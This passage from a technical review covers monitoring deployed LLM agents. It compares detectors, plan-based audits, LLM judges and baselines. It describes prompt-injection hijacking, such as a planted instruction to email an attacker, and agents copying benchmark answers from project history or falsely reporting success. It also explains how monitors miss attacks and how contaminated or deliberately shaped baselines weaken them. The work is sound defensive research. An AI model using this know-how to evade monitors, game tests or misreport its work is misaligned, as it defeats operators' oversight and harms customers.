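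This result may not hold for every kind of feature. Abbasi and colleagues contrast it with *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, in which the score of a detector that relied on tool names and other metadata fell from 0.898 to 0.640 on new tasks. The detector's features included a fingerprint of each call's arguments, which can identify a particular task. AgentDrift is also an easy test of how well a detector handles new tasks, because the same model wrote all the runs from similar instructions.

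### Fewer familiar tools

To isolate the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a random share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names from the detectors during testing and changed nothing else about the runs. The table compares full tool coverage with none. The last row shows results for a version of the sequence detector trained with some tool names hidden.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
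|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence, some names hidden in training | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The sequence detector was the best on familiar tools but the worst on unfamiliar ones. Somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, it fell behind the combined detector, which in turn fell behind the behaviour detector. With no known tools, the sequence detector flagged 74% of good runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, fewer than 3% of its alerts would be real, even if it caught every attack.

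The pattern was similar when Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on four domains and tested them on the fifth, where every tool was new. The sequence detector's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the test domain, while the behaviour detector's AUROC did not change measurably in any domain.

This test is harsher than most operators will face. If the shop adds one tool for changing delivery addresses, most of its agent's calls will still use familiar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on the recorded AgentDojo runs, holding out one type of software at a time, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector, so the crossing point near 50% coverage may be specific to AgentDrift. Operators can measure coverage with only a few unlabelled runs and a list of the tools in the training data.

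### Why unfamiliar tools look like attacks

The combined detector counts a run's calls to each tool it saw in training, and it learned how much each call should raise or lower its estimate that the run is an attack. When a run uses only unfamiliar tools, all these counts are zero, which never occurred in training. The detector's formula still produces a value for this case, and that value happens to multiply the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven.

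Every run in the new domain gets the same increase, which doesn't affect their ranking but pushes many more good runs over the threshold. The ranking still gets worse, because the detector learned its weights for the ten behavioural features alongside the tool counts, and those weights work less well without the counts.

The sequence detector represents each tool by 32 numbers learned during training. It has a spare entry for unknown tools, but no training run contained an unknown tool, so the detector never learned useful numbers for that entry. This part of the network alone raised the log-odds of an attack for good runs in the new domains by about 6.5 on average compared with good training runs, which multiplies the odds by more than 600.

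To prepare the detector for unknown tools, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name in the training runs with the unknown entry 20% of the time, a form of *dropout*, which is a standard technique. As the table shows, this kept the false-positive rate almost constant as coverage fell, without making the detector worse on familiar tools.

Dropout gives the detector no information about what a new tool does, however. When none of the tools were known, the retrained sequence detector still ranked runs less well than the behaviour detector, at 0.794 against 0.830. When Abbasi and colleagues used a similar method on the combined detector, it learned to ignore the missing counts and ranked runs in the new domains almost exactly as the behaviour detector did.

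The step detector avoids the problem because it reads tool names as text, and a new name like "change_delivery_address" is made of familiar words. Its AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in the five held-out domains, but its threshold was much less reliable. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% on familiar tools to about 5% in medicine and coding and 11% in web browsing. In banking and email the threshold was too high, so the detector caught only 35% of attacks in banking and 62% in email. An operator could not have known in advance whether to expect false positives or missed attacks.

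### Resetting the threshold with 200 runs

At 100 runs a day, the shop would have 200 unlabelled (unchecked) runs of its new agent after two days. Abbasi and colleagues tested whether that many are enough to correct a detector's threshold. In each held-out domain, they moved the threshold until the detector flagged the same share of runs as it had on familiar tools. This reduced the combined detector's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%.

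The method controls the number of alerts, but it can't improve the detector's ranking of runs. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector's recall after this adjustment was only 12% to 27%. Suppose the shop has 1,000 runs, including 20 attacks. On familiar tools, the sequence detector would raise about 58 alerts, and 14 of them would be real. If the shop moved the threshold to get 58 alerts from the new agent, and recall was 20%, only 4 would be real. Staff would get the number of alerts they expected and no sign that the detector had missed 16 attacks.

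Matching the old alert rate also assumes that attacks are about as common as before. If the new agent faces more of them, the shop will miss some by holding the alert rate constant. The match is also imprecise. If the target is 58 alerts per 1,000 runs, only about 12 of the 200 runs will be above the threshold, so the alert rate on later runs could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

If staff check the 200 runs first, the shop can instead set the threshold from the good ones, as described earlier.

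### A different benchmark

In the hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on AgentDrift and used them on AgentDojo. As a control, they also trained each type of detector on AgentDojo and tested it on other AgentDojo user tasks, to see whether the features can detect attacks there at all.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
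|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. At its original threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of good runs and 22.5% of attacked ones, while the text detector flagged nothing. The failure to transfer is clearest for the sequence, step and text detectors, because they all worked well in the control, where they were trained on AgentDojo. The behaviour detector was fairly weak even in the control, so its features may suit AgentDojo badly.

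A more likely cause than unfamiliar tools is that the behaviour, step and text detectors had learned peculiarities of AgentDrift. Only 7 of the 67 tools in AgentDojo also appear in AgentDrift, but all three detectors had ranked runs well in AgentDrift domains where every tool was new, so unfamiliar tools can't be the whole explanation.

The length of tool outputs is one example. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tend to have short outputs, even at their harmless steps, which suggests that the short outputs are a quirk of the model that wrote the runs. Removing the two features that measure output length lowered the behaviour detector's AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22 in the held-out domains. In AgentDojo, attacked runs have slightly longer outputs than good ones, so short outputs there are a sign of a good run, not an attack.

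The text detector had learned other shortcuts, such as the word "2026", which appears in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary good runs but in fewer than 5% of its attacked ones. AgentDojo has a shortcut too, since at least one of five stock attack phrases appears in 99.6% of attacked runs and in none of the good ones. A simple search for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. However, they also appear in 95% of the runs in which an attack failed, so the search detects attempts to hijack the agent but is little help in telling whether they succeeded.

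In Abbasi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the behaviour, combined and sequence detectors did worse on attacker goals that were absent from training (AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72) than on new user tasks (0.74 to 0.84). An operator who tests a detector only on new user tasks may therefore overestimate how well it will handle a new kind of attack.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks, their definitions of a successful attack and how their runs were produced, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop in performance. It also covers only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. GPT-4o produced 81% of the attacked AgentDojo runs, but reweighting the runs to correct for this barely changed the combined detector's result. Attacks can be detected in both benchmarks, since an untrained monitor in the same study, which uses a language model to judge each action, ranked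 runs well on both.

### How other evaluations tested transfer

Few earlier evaluations could have revealed a failure like this. Of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, eight tested some change between the training and test data, usually a limited one such as new tasks or new types of anomaly. Six included no test on a second benchmark or data source, and the other five included only a partial one. One of those five took its good runs from one benchmark and its attacks from another, so a detector could have scored well just by telling the benchmarks apart. Only four of the eleven reported a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUROC, and none varied the share of attacks. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some work.

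*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most encouraging result among the audited studies. Liu and colleagues created faulty runs by changing one step of a good run and having a language model continue from the mistake. They fine-tuned a small language model to decide whether a run contains an error and to find the faulty step. In one experiment, they trained it on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks and tested it on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical setting, such as cleaning an object.

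The fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 83.1% in the new domain, compared with 83.8% when that domain was included in training and 70.9% for a baseline without any of this training. Training on other domains therefore provided about 94% of the possible improvement. The ability to find the faulty step transferred less well. The model found it in 38% of cases, compared with 53% after training on the new domain and 11% for the baseline, so about two-thirds of the improvement carried over.

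This is compatible with the failure on AgentDojo. Like the step detector, the model in *TrajAD* reads runs as text and moved to a new domain within the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues made the errors in every domain by the same method, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that method. Half the runs contained errors, only one domain was held out, and the errors were procedural mistakes such as repeated actions, with no attacker. The result is good evidence that a text-based detector can recognise familiar kinds of mistake in unfamiliar work, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise new kinds.

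A change in how a system records its runs can also cause problems for a detector. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a detector trained on runs in two formats, plain-language commands and structured tool calls. An early version, which learned only to match plans with tasks, had an F1 score of about 0.82 but suffered from *negative transfer*, meaning that learning from one format made it worse on the other. Advani does not report the size of this effect. The final version also learned the usual order of steps, and scored 0.88 and 0.94 on the two formats.

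Advani then tested the final version on two outside collections of faulty runs, where it caught 86% and 92%. Neither collection contained good runs, so the false-positive rate is unknown. A detector that flagged every run would have caught 100% in both. If the unfamiliar data raised every run's score, as unfamiliar tools did for the sequence detector, that would have inflated these detection rates.

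### A different agent

A new agent may use familiar tools but run on a different model. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 345,667 runs and found that agents' behaviour has a stable structure that depends on the underlying model, even after accounting for task and harness. A detector trained on one model's behaviour could therefore flag another model's normal behaviour as suspicious.

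*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) measured how much a change of model affects a detector. The detector turns each action and tool output into numbers, combines them into a summary of the run, and checks whether the summary is closer to those of successful or failed runs of the same task. Gill and colleagues tested it with three models on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, always using tasks absent from training.

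The detector had an average AUROC of 0.795 when it was trained on one model and tested on another. Training on two models and testing on the third raised this to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached on models included in its training. The extra model added no new tasks, so the improvement came from more varied behaviour in the training data. A detector trained on several models is therefore a better choice for an organisation that wants to use one built elsewhere.

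On an unfamiliar benchmark, the same detector did no better than its network had before any training, and sometimes did worse. More training data didn't help. As in the experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, moving to a new benchmark reduced performance far more than a milder change did.

The method is also hard to use during a cold start because, in its standard setting, it needs four successful and four failed runs of each task. A shop whose customers all have different problems may never collect enough repeat runs of any one task. Gill and colleagues also left out tasks that an agent always completed or always failed, and they predicted success or failure rather than attacks.

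### A baseline that has gone stale

Sometimes the agent stays the same but its settings change. Naagarajan and Streif built an activation baseline from airline runs in which Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word. They then collected 150 new runs in which the model chose its words with some randomness, and 41 of them succeeded.

| Agent | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.818 |
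| Changed | Original | 0.793 |
| Changed | Rebuilt from the changed agent's successes | 0.814 |

Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a stale baseline lowers AUROC and that rebuilding the baseline reverses the drop. However, the drop of 0.025 may have little to do with the change to the agent. The original AUROC of 0.818 appears to come from scoring successful runs against a baseline that included them, the same bias that added 0.06 to the AUROC on the combined airline and retail runs. None of the changed agent's runs were in the original baseline, so they lacked this advantage until the baseline was rebuilt, which may have restored it.

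The change was also small, since the model, instructions and tools stayed the same. Switching to a new model would be a much bigger change. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each step in this setup and Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, so a baseline for one can't be applied to the other. The test measured only AUROC, which doesn't show whether the old threshold still worked.

Naagarajan and Streif are less clear about whether a baseline transfers between airline and retail work. In their results, they report that AUROC across domains stays close to AUROC within each domain, and they attribute an earlier failure to a retail baseline built from only five successful runs. In their limitations, however, they warn that a baseline doesn't transfer cleanly between domains or to a changed agent, and that each deployment needs its own.

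Their other figures suggest that whether a monitor works on a new task depends on what it measures. Failed airline runs are usually longer than successful ones (AUROC 0.740 for length), but failed retail runs are slightly shorter (AUROC 0.456). A monitor that learned from airline runs to flag long conversations as likely failures would therefore do worse than chance on retail runs.

The text detector had an AUROC of 0.694 on airline tasks and 0.612 on retail, but only 0.551 on both together. This suggests that the same distance from normal text meant different things in the two domains. The activation detector had no such drop, with an AUROC of 0.783 on airline tasks, 0.794 on retail and 0.787 on both together.

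The optimistic statement is therefore plausible for detectors that use activations, at least when they move between two kinds of customer service with the same agent and the same simulated customers. A shop without access to activations has to rely on text, run length and tool calls, and for these it is safer to follow the warning.

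## Experiments on detectors that need no history

If the shop can't trust a borrowed detector and its agent has no record yet, it can use a fallback detector, which gets its standard of acceptable behaviour from somewhere other than past runs. Fixed rules need a person who knows what the agent must never do. A plan-based check needs a clear user request and a list of available tools. A language-model judge relies on the model's general knowledge and any instructions the shop writes for it. A comparison between agents needs at least one other agent doing the same tasks.

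### Fixed rules

Fixed rules, such as a ban on refunding more than the customer paid, take almost no computation to check. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for writing such rules, and its developers wrote their first ones by hand from detailed descriptions of each risk.

A simple rule can catch policy violations that a language-model judge misses. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations and recorded every change the agent made to the database. Human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that customers aren't allowed to cancel. A rule that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one happened caught all 11. A language-model judge approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was shown, and a judge using a stronger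 model approved 6.

The rule used the benchmark's answer key to tell whether a task called for a change, an advantage a shop would not have. It also doesn't check what the change was. If a customer is due £30 and the agent refunds £3,000, the run passes because the task called for a change and one happened.

Rules can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks tool use against written policies, notes that a rule's consistency doesn't make the policy correct or complete. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a rule that stopped long runs on the assumption that the agent was stuck. The developers turned it off after deployment data showed that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

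### A plan made from the user's request

Shavit's audit creates new rules for each task. Before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted, a language model uses the user's request and the full list of tools to write a plan. The plan lists the tools the task should need, limits their arguments where the request determines them, and sets the order of calls where order matters. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan in a few millionths of a second.

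In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to an event and what their email addresses are. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email the attacker, and the audit blocks the resulting call because the plan doesn't include sending email.

Shavit tested the audit on recorded AgentDojo runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the 76 tasks held back for testing, 45.7% of attacks succeeded without the audit. The table shows how many attacks would still have succeeded as Shavit added each check, and how many harmless tasks the audit would have flagged.

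| Checks | Attacks that get through | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged if lookups are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.6% |

The exempt lookups only read the user's own data, for example by searching their email. Exempting them let no additional attacks through, because the harm came when the agent later sent or changed something. Fetching a web page is different, since the address can carry stolen data out. When Shavit exempted that too, attack success under the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. (The paper's headline figure for the full audit is 3.3%, because it counts an attack as stopped only if the audit flags the first malicious call, even a lookup.)

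False alarms are the main drawback. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. If 2% of runs were hijacked, the check on permitted tools with lookups exempt would have a precision of about 15%. The full audit with the same exemption would stop more attacks, but its precision would be only 6%.

### Hijacking, takeover and drift

Shavit also compared the audit with behavioural baselines, using simulated sessions of about 51 calls from 12 users. In some sessions, injected instructions hijacked one or two tasks. In others, another person took over the account, or the requests gradually came to resemble another user's. The table shows the share of affected calls that each detector caught while flagging 5% of good calls. Random flagging would catch 5% of affected calls.

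| Detector | Injected calls | Account takeover | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-based audit (tools and arguments) | 76% | 5% | 5% |
| Baseline from the current session | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| Baseline from 24 earlier sessions | 7% | 24% | 13% |

Another version of the cross-session baseline, which also used the audit's verdicts, caught 12% of injected calls.

Missing history explains only part of the gap on injected calls. The in-session baseline produces no scores before the twentieth event, but the cross-session baseline had a full history and caught even fewer injected calls. Both summarise the last 20 events, so a few injected calls probably change the summary too little to stand out.

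The audit did no better than chance at detecting takeovers, because the agent makes new plans from the new person's requests and its calls match those plans. An organisation whose plan check works well therefore still has a reason to build a baseline.

The 5% false-positive rate applies to calls, so a harmless session of 51 calls would produce two or three false alarms on average.

All of these results come from replayed logs. Shavit assumes that the agent gives up when the audit stops a call, but a real agent might find another way to reach the attacker's goal or finish the user's task. None of the attacks was adapted to the audit. In a live pilot with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the pilot couldn't show whether the audit helps. Even if the 20 runs were independent, this result would fit a true success rate of up to about 14%. Shavit works for Silverfort,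 a security vendor, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a current agent.

Some live evidence supports a simpler version of the idea. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a language model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. With the same older GPT-4o, this defence reduced attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% without it. Shavit does not claim to outperform this defence.

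### Language models as judges

A language-model judge needs only a prompt, so it can monitor an agent from the first day. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt that Meta released as part of its LlamaFirewall security software. At each step of a run, a model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the newest step serves a goal other than the user's. AlignmentCheck flags the run if the model finds any such step.

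| Judge | Benchmark | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Both judges ranked AgentDojo runs well without training on the benchmark, while detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing there. However, Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the judges' results may be somewhat optimistic.

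The two models had almost the same AUROC on AgentDojo, but Sonnet's precision (95% interval 20% to 59%) was more than three times Llama's. On AgentDrift, Sonnet raised more false alarms than Llama. More than a quarter of the good runs there were designed to look suspicious, which may explain part of the increase. A new operator can't tell from published results whether a judge will flag 4% or 31% of its good runs, but can measure the rate on the first hundred or so runs that staff review.

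AlignmentCheck also depends on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names on AgentDrift, Llama's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765. The shop should therefore give new tools descriptive names.

Judges have done much worse at detecting that an agent failed. To test this on silent failures in simulated customer service, Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B whether each run had succeeded. It called 99% of the runs failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.433, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

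Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar weakness with more judges. The study tested whether they could detect false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but, according to the system's records, has not. Across five models and five prompts, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.640 at separating false successes from real ones. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as payments and shopping, the best result was 0.54. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

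Advani traced the errors to misleading cues. In customer service, judges tended to believe confident closing messages such as "your refund has been processed". AppWorld runs had no closing messages, and judges there treated long sequences of actions as a sign of success.

When each method could flag 10% of runs, a small trained classifier caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the classifier needs labelled examples, and its AUROC was only about 0.69 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. A shop would have to collect at least 50 confirmed false successes first, so the classifier is more useful later than at launch.

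*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a general judge with a specialised one on runs by six agent models. The judges looked for faults in how an agent worked, such as ignoring an error or changing data before resolving an ambiguity. GPT-5.4 with no examples and a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 each caught 81% of faulty runs. However, GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of all runs when only 15% were faulty, so only 29% of its flags were correct. The fine-tuned model's precision was 66%, and its F1 score was 0.729, compared with 0.426 for GPT-5.4.

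The fine-tuned model also worked on an unfamiliar agent. When Liu and colleagues left one of the six agent models out of the training data, the F1 score on that agent's runs was 0.767, compared with 0.793 with it included. The tasks came from the same benchmark, though, and another language model had written the training labels. The fine-tuned model may have an advantage partly because it learned that labeller's habits.

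An easier remedy is to give the judge a guide to exactly what counts as a fault, which an operator can write before its agent has completed a run. On 300 runs labelled by people, a written guide to the five types of fault raised GPT-5.4's F1 score from 0.286 to 0.557 and MiniMax-M3's from 0.303 to 0.704. Only 25 of these runs were faulty, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### When the trace contains the answer

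These results conflict less than they seem to. In a hijacked run, the trace usually contains both the user's request and the action that departs from it, so a judge can compare them. Task success may depend on something outside the trace. In Naagarajan and Streif's experiment, it depended on the final state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same handover to a human as a failed one.

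If the shop's agent promises a refund for the cracked kettle but never calls the refund tool, even a fixed rule could detect the missing call in the trace. If the agent refunds a customer who isn't entitled to a refund, the judge needs the shop's refund rules as well as the trace. If the bank rejects the payment an hour later, the trace won't show it, and the shop has to check its payment records.

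A judge can also perform poorly when it has the right information. Advani gave judges the full specification of each task, and the best AUROC was only 0.632. With the policy document, Im's strongest judge caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked most of the correct runs as failures.

Some designs withhold part of the trace on purpose. Shavit adds a reasoning model that reviews the calls the audit flags, but doesn't show it any tool outputs, so that instructions planted there can't reach it. AlignmentCheck didn't see tool outputs in the tests either. Without those outputs, neither can tell where a call's argument came from. If the shop's agent emails a refund confirmation, the judge can't check whether the address came from the order record or from a line that an attacker planted in a complaint.

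A summary can also lose information by accident. Im tested safety checks meant to prevent forbidden changes and found no significant reduction in those changes. In the runs Im traced, the checks rejected valid requests because the summary they received left out the order's status and the customer's authentication.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Like fixed rules, judges can miss problems that nobody has described to them. *Hodoscope* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when shown a coding agent looking up the answer in a project's history, called this "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after it was given a report describing the exploit.

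The tool Hodoscope looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups can be different agents on the same tasks, or the same agent on different tasks. A language model summarises each action in general terms, so that searching for a function is described the same way in any project. Hodoscope then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group has unusually many actions. A person inspects examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

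Hodoscope revealed that agents on Commit0, a coding benchmark, could copy the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. In three tests, reviewers following Hodoscope's ranking would have reached a confirmed problem within about four actions on average, 6 to 23 times faster than by reading actions at random.

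The shop could use this method before launch by giving its new agent and an older one the same few hundred test complaints. The method needs no history of the new agent, but it does need a batch of runs, so the shop couldn't use it to check the first customer's refund as it happens. It also works less well if all the agents misbehave in the same way, or if the misbehaviour is too rare to form a cluster. A harmless difference, such as checking the refund rules twice, would stand out as much as a harmful one.

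Once reviewers find a problem, they can describe it to a judge, but this doesn't always help. On another coding benchmark, adding six examples of cheating to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.619 to 0.684. For GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, adding the examples lowered AUROC from 0.967 to 0.926 and recall at a 5% false-positive rate from 86% to 58%. The shop should therefore test a revised prompt before replacing the old one.

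### How false positives add up

Suppose the shop uses the check on permitted tools, with lookups exempt, and AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDojo, they wrongly flag 8.8% and 3.8% of harmless work. If staff review every run that either detector flags, and the false alarms are independent, the combined false-positive rate is

1 − (1 − 0.088) × (1 − 0.038) = 12.3%.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives this formula for any number of detectors. If the false alarms aren't independent, the combined rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates, here 8.8% and 12.6%.

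Using the tool check and the judge together also raises recall. The tool check stops about 79% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the judge catches 88%. If their misses are independent, together they catch about 98%. In 1,000 runs, 20 of them hijacked, staff would get about 140 alarms, of which 19 or 20 would be real. That is a precision of 14%, less than half the judge's precision alone.

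The shop could instead review only runs that both detectors flag. If their errors were independent, recall would be 70% and the false-positive rate 0.3%, giving about 14 real alarms and 3 false ones. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because both detectors compare the agent's calls with the same request, and an unusual but legitimate task may trigger both. If the tool check also flagged every good run that the judge wrongly flags, there would be 37 false alarms instead of 3.

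Shavit's results suggest that such overlap is common. With lookups exempt and the order check turned off, the reasoning model cleared only 7 of the 28 harmless calls that the audit had flagged, and none of the 226 harmful calls. The share of harmless tasks flagged fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, a useful reduction but far smaller than expected if the two checks were independent.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models' internal features, states the general principle for combining two monitors. Flagging a case when either monitor raises an alarm helps if the monitors miss different bad cases, and requiring both alarms helps if the monitors raise different false alarms.

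Each added detector helps less. In *Online Shift Detection*, the best single detector caught 46 of 49 test cases, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third caught no more. To keep the total false-positive rate at 5% with three detectors, an operator must limit each one to about 1.7%. A baseline then needs 179 held-back good runs, instead of 59, to set its threshold with 95% confidence.

An operator can also merge the detectors' scores into one. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) did this with two detectors and found that 33% of failures were detected by one but missed by the other. Across eight data sets, the merged score had an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for the separate detectors. But on seven of the eight, it was no better than the better detector for that data set. Merging is therefore most useful when an operator doesn't yet know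 which detector suits its agent, as during a cold start.

Merging can also make a detector worse. When Shavit added the audit's verdicts to the cross-session baseline, detection of account takeovers fell from 24% to 20%. The verdicts contained no information about who was making the requests, so they only added noise.

### Handing over to a baseline

In *From Zero to Hero*, Reiss, Kour and colleagues (2024) tested a detector for chatbots that should answer only certain kinds of question. It starts with an example question for each permitted topic and measures how far a new question is from the nearest example. As real questions arrive, it gradually adapts to them by assigning each to the closest topic and moving that topic's centre to the median of the example and the assigned questions. The median limits the influence of the few unsuitable questions, which made up 5% of the stream in the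 main tests.

On one set of banking questions, a detector that used only the examples had an average AUROC of 0.831. Over roughly the first 50 real questions, a detector that used only those questions averaged 0.648, and the combined method averaged 0.823. Over the whole stream of about 500 questions, the detector that used only real questions averaged 0.822, and the combined method averaged 0.892. The combined method avoided most of the early weakness of relying on real questions alone, and it improved as data arrived. Reiss and colleagues tested single questions to a chatbot, so agent runs with many steps may need more data.

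The shop could begin the handover with the tool check and the judge, which have a combined false-positive rate of about 12%. Staff read every run in the first few days anyway, so they can record which detector flags which good runs. Meanwhile, the shop builds a baseline and lets it score runs without raising alarms. Once another 59 good runs have set the baseline's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, the shop can turn on its alarms.

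| Stage | Combined false-positive rate if errors are independent | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool check and judge | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Baseline added | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| Tool check corrected | 12.6% | 13.2% |

The last row uses what staff learned from the early reviews. Suppose half of the tool check's false alarms come from two low-risk tools that the plans often omit, such as one that adds a note to a customer's record. If the shop always permits those tools, the check's false-positive rate falls from 8.8% to 4.4%, which makes room for the baseline. The shop shouldn't do this for tools that send money or data, however many false alarms they cause.

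The early runs also show how often each detector raises an alarm, which the shop can use without labelling any runs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a test on computer-security alerts in which adding up all the alerts gave a recall of 61% with 399 false alarms a day, while giving more weight to rules that rarely fired gave 62% with 30.

Turning off the tool check entirely would save more review time, but it would be risky because Shavit's baselines caught so few injected calls. Before retiring any detector, the shop should check which bad runs, including staged attacks, only that detector has caught. The fallback detectors will also be useful when the shop adds a tool or the provider changes the model, because staff can rely on them and ignore the baseline's scores for the affected runs until the baseline has new data.

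## Baselines that contain unsafe behaviour

When the shop switches from its fallback detectors to a baseline, any unsafe runs those detectors missed become part of what the monitor treats as normal.

### How unsafe runs move the threshold

Suppose the shop has 100 reference runs, and in 10 of them the agent made a long series of lookups and sent customer data to an outside address. Nobody noticed, and these 10 runs have the highest anomaly scores. The shop wants to flag 5% of good runs, so it puts the threshold at the 95th percentile, but the five reference runs above it are all unsafe. If later runs resemble the first 100, the monitor will flag half of the unsafe ones and none of the good ones.

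Staff would think this monitor was excellent because it raises five alarms per 100 runs, as planned, and all five are for unsafe runs. If the shop removed the 10 unsafe runs and set the threshold from the other 90, the monitor would catch all the unsafe runs and flag four or five good ones. Precision would fall from 100% to about 69%, so an operator who looked only at precision would prefer the contaminated baseline.

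Let c be the share of unsafe runs in the reference set and α the target false-positive rate. If every unsafe run scores above every good one, and c is larger than α, then

recall = α / c.

If c is smaller than α, the monitor still catches all runs of this kind. In this example, 3% contamination therefore doesn't reduce recall at a 5% target, but it cuts recall to a third at a 1% target. The higher threshold can also cause the monitor to miss other attacks that score above the good runs but below the contaminating ones.

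A rule that flags only runs scoring above all 59 reference runs is especially fragile, because one unsafe reference run can set the threshold. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a set of 59 has a 45% chance of containing at least one. If reviewers first remove 80% of the unsafe runs, the chance falls to 11%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version for conformal p-values. With n₀ good and n₁ bad reference runs,

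false-positive rate ≤ α − n₁ / (n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the bad reference runs that score at or below the threshold. For the shop, the conformal rule puts the threshold at the 96th of the 100 scores. Six of the ten unsafe runs are at or below it, so F is 0.6 and the false-positive rate is at most 1.2%, well under the 5% target. The effect reverses if bad runs look more ordinary than good ones. Ten unsafe runs with low scores would leave five of the 90 good runs above a 95th-percentile threshold, a rate of 5.6%.

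Bashari and colleagues also measured how much contamination reduced detection on six image data sets. With a 1% target for false alarms and 5% contamination, their detector flagged only 0.4% of normal images, and a clean reference set would have almost doubled the number of abnormal images it caught. With a 3% target, a clean set would have raised detection by 45%. They assume that bad cases are not adversarial, but someone who can influence an agent's early runs may be able to deliberately shape its baseline.

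### Lists that one run can spoil

A single unsafe run can be enough to add a path to a monitor's permitted list, whereas a threshold depends on the share of runs that are unsafe. AgentGuardian, the monitor that learns rules from a trial period, lets one tool follow another if this happened in at least one trial run. Abaev and colleagues assume that the trial contains no misleading activity. If the shop's agent exports customer records and then sends an email even once during the trial, the monitor will permit that order of calls afterwards, though its checks on the tools' inputs may still stop the email.

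More history makes this problem worse. If one run in 1,000 takes a particular unsafe path, that path has a 6% chance of appearing in a list built from 60 runs and a 63% chance of appearing in one built from 1,000. The longer list also contains more legitimate paths, so it causes fewer false alarms, which could lead the operator to trust it more.

### Successful runs that broke the rules

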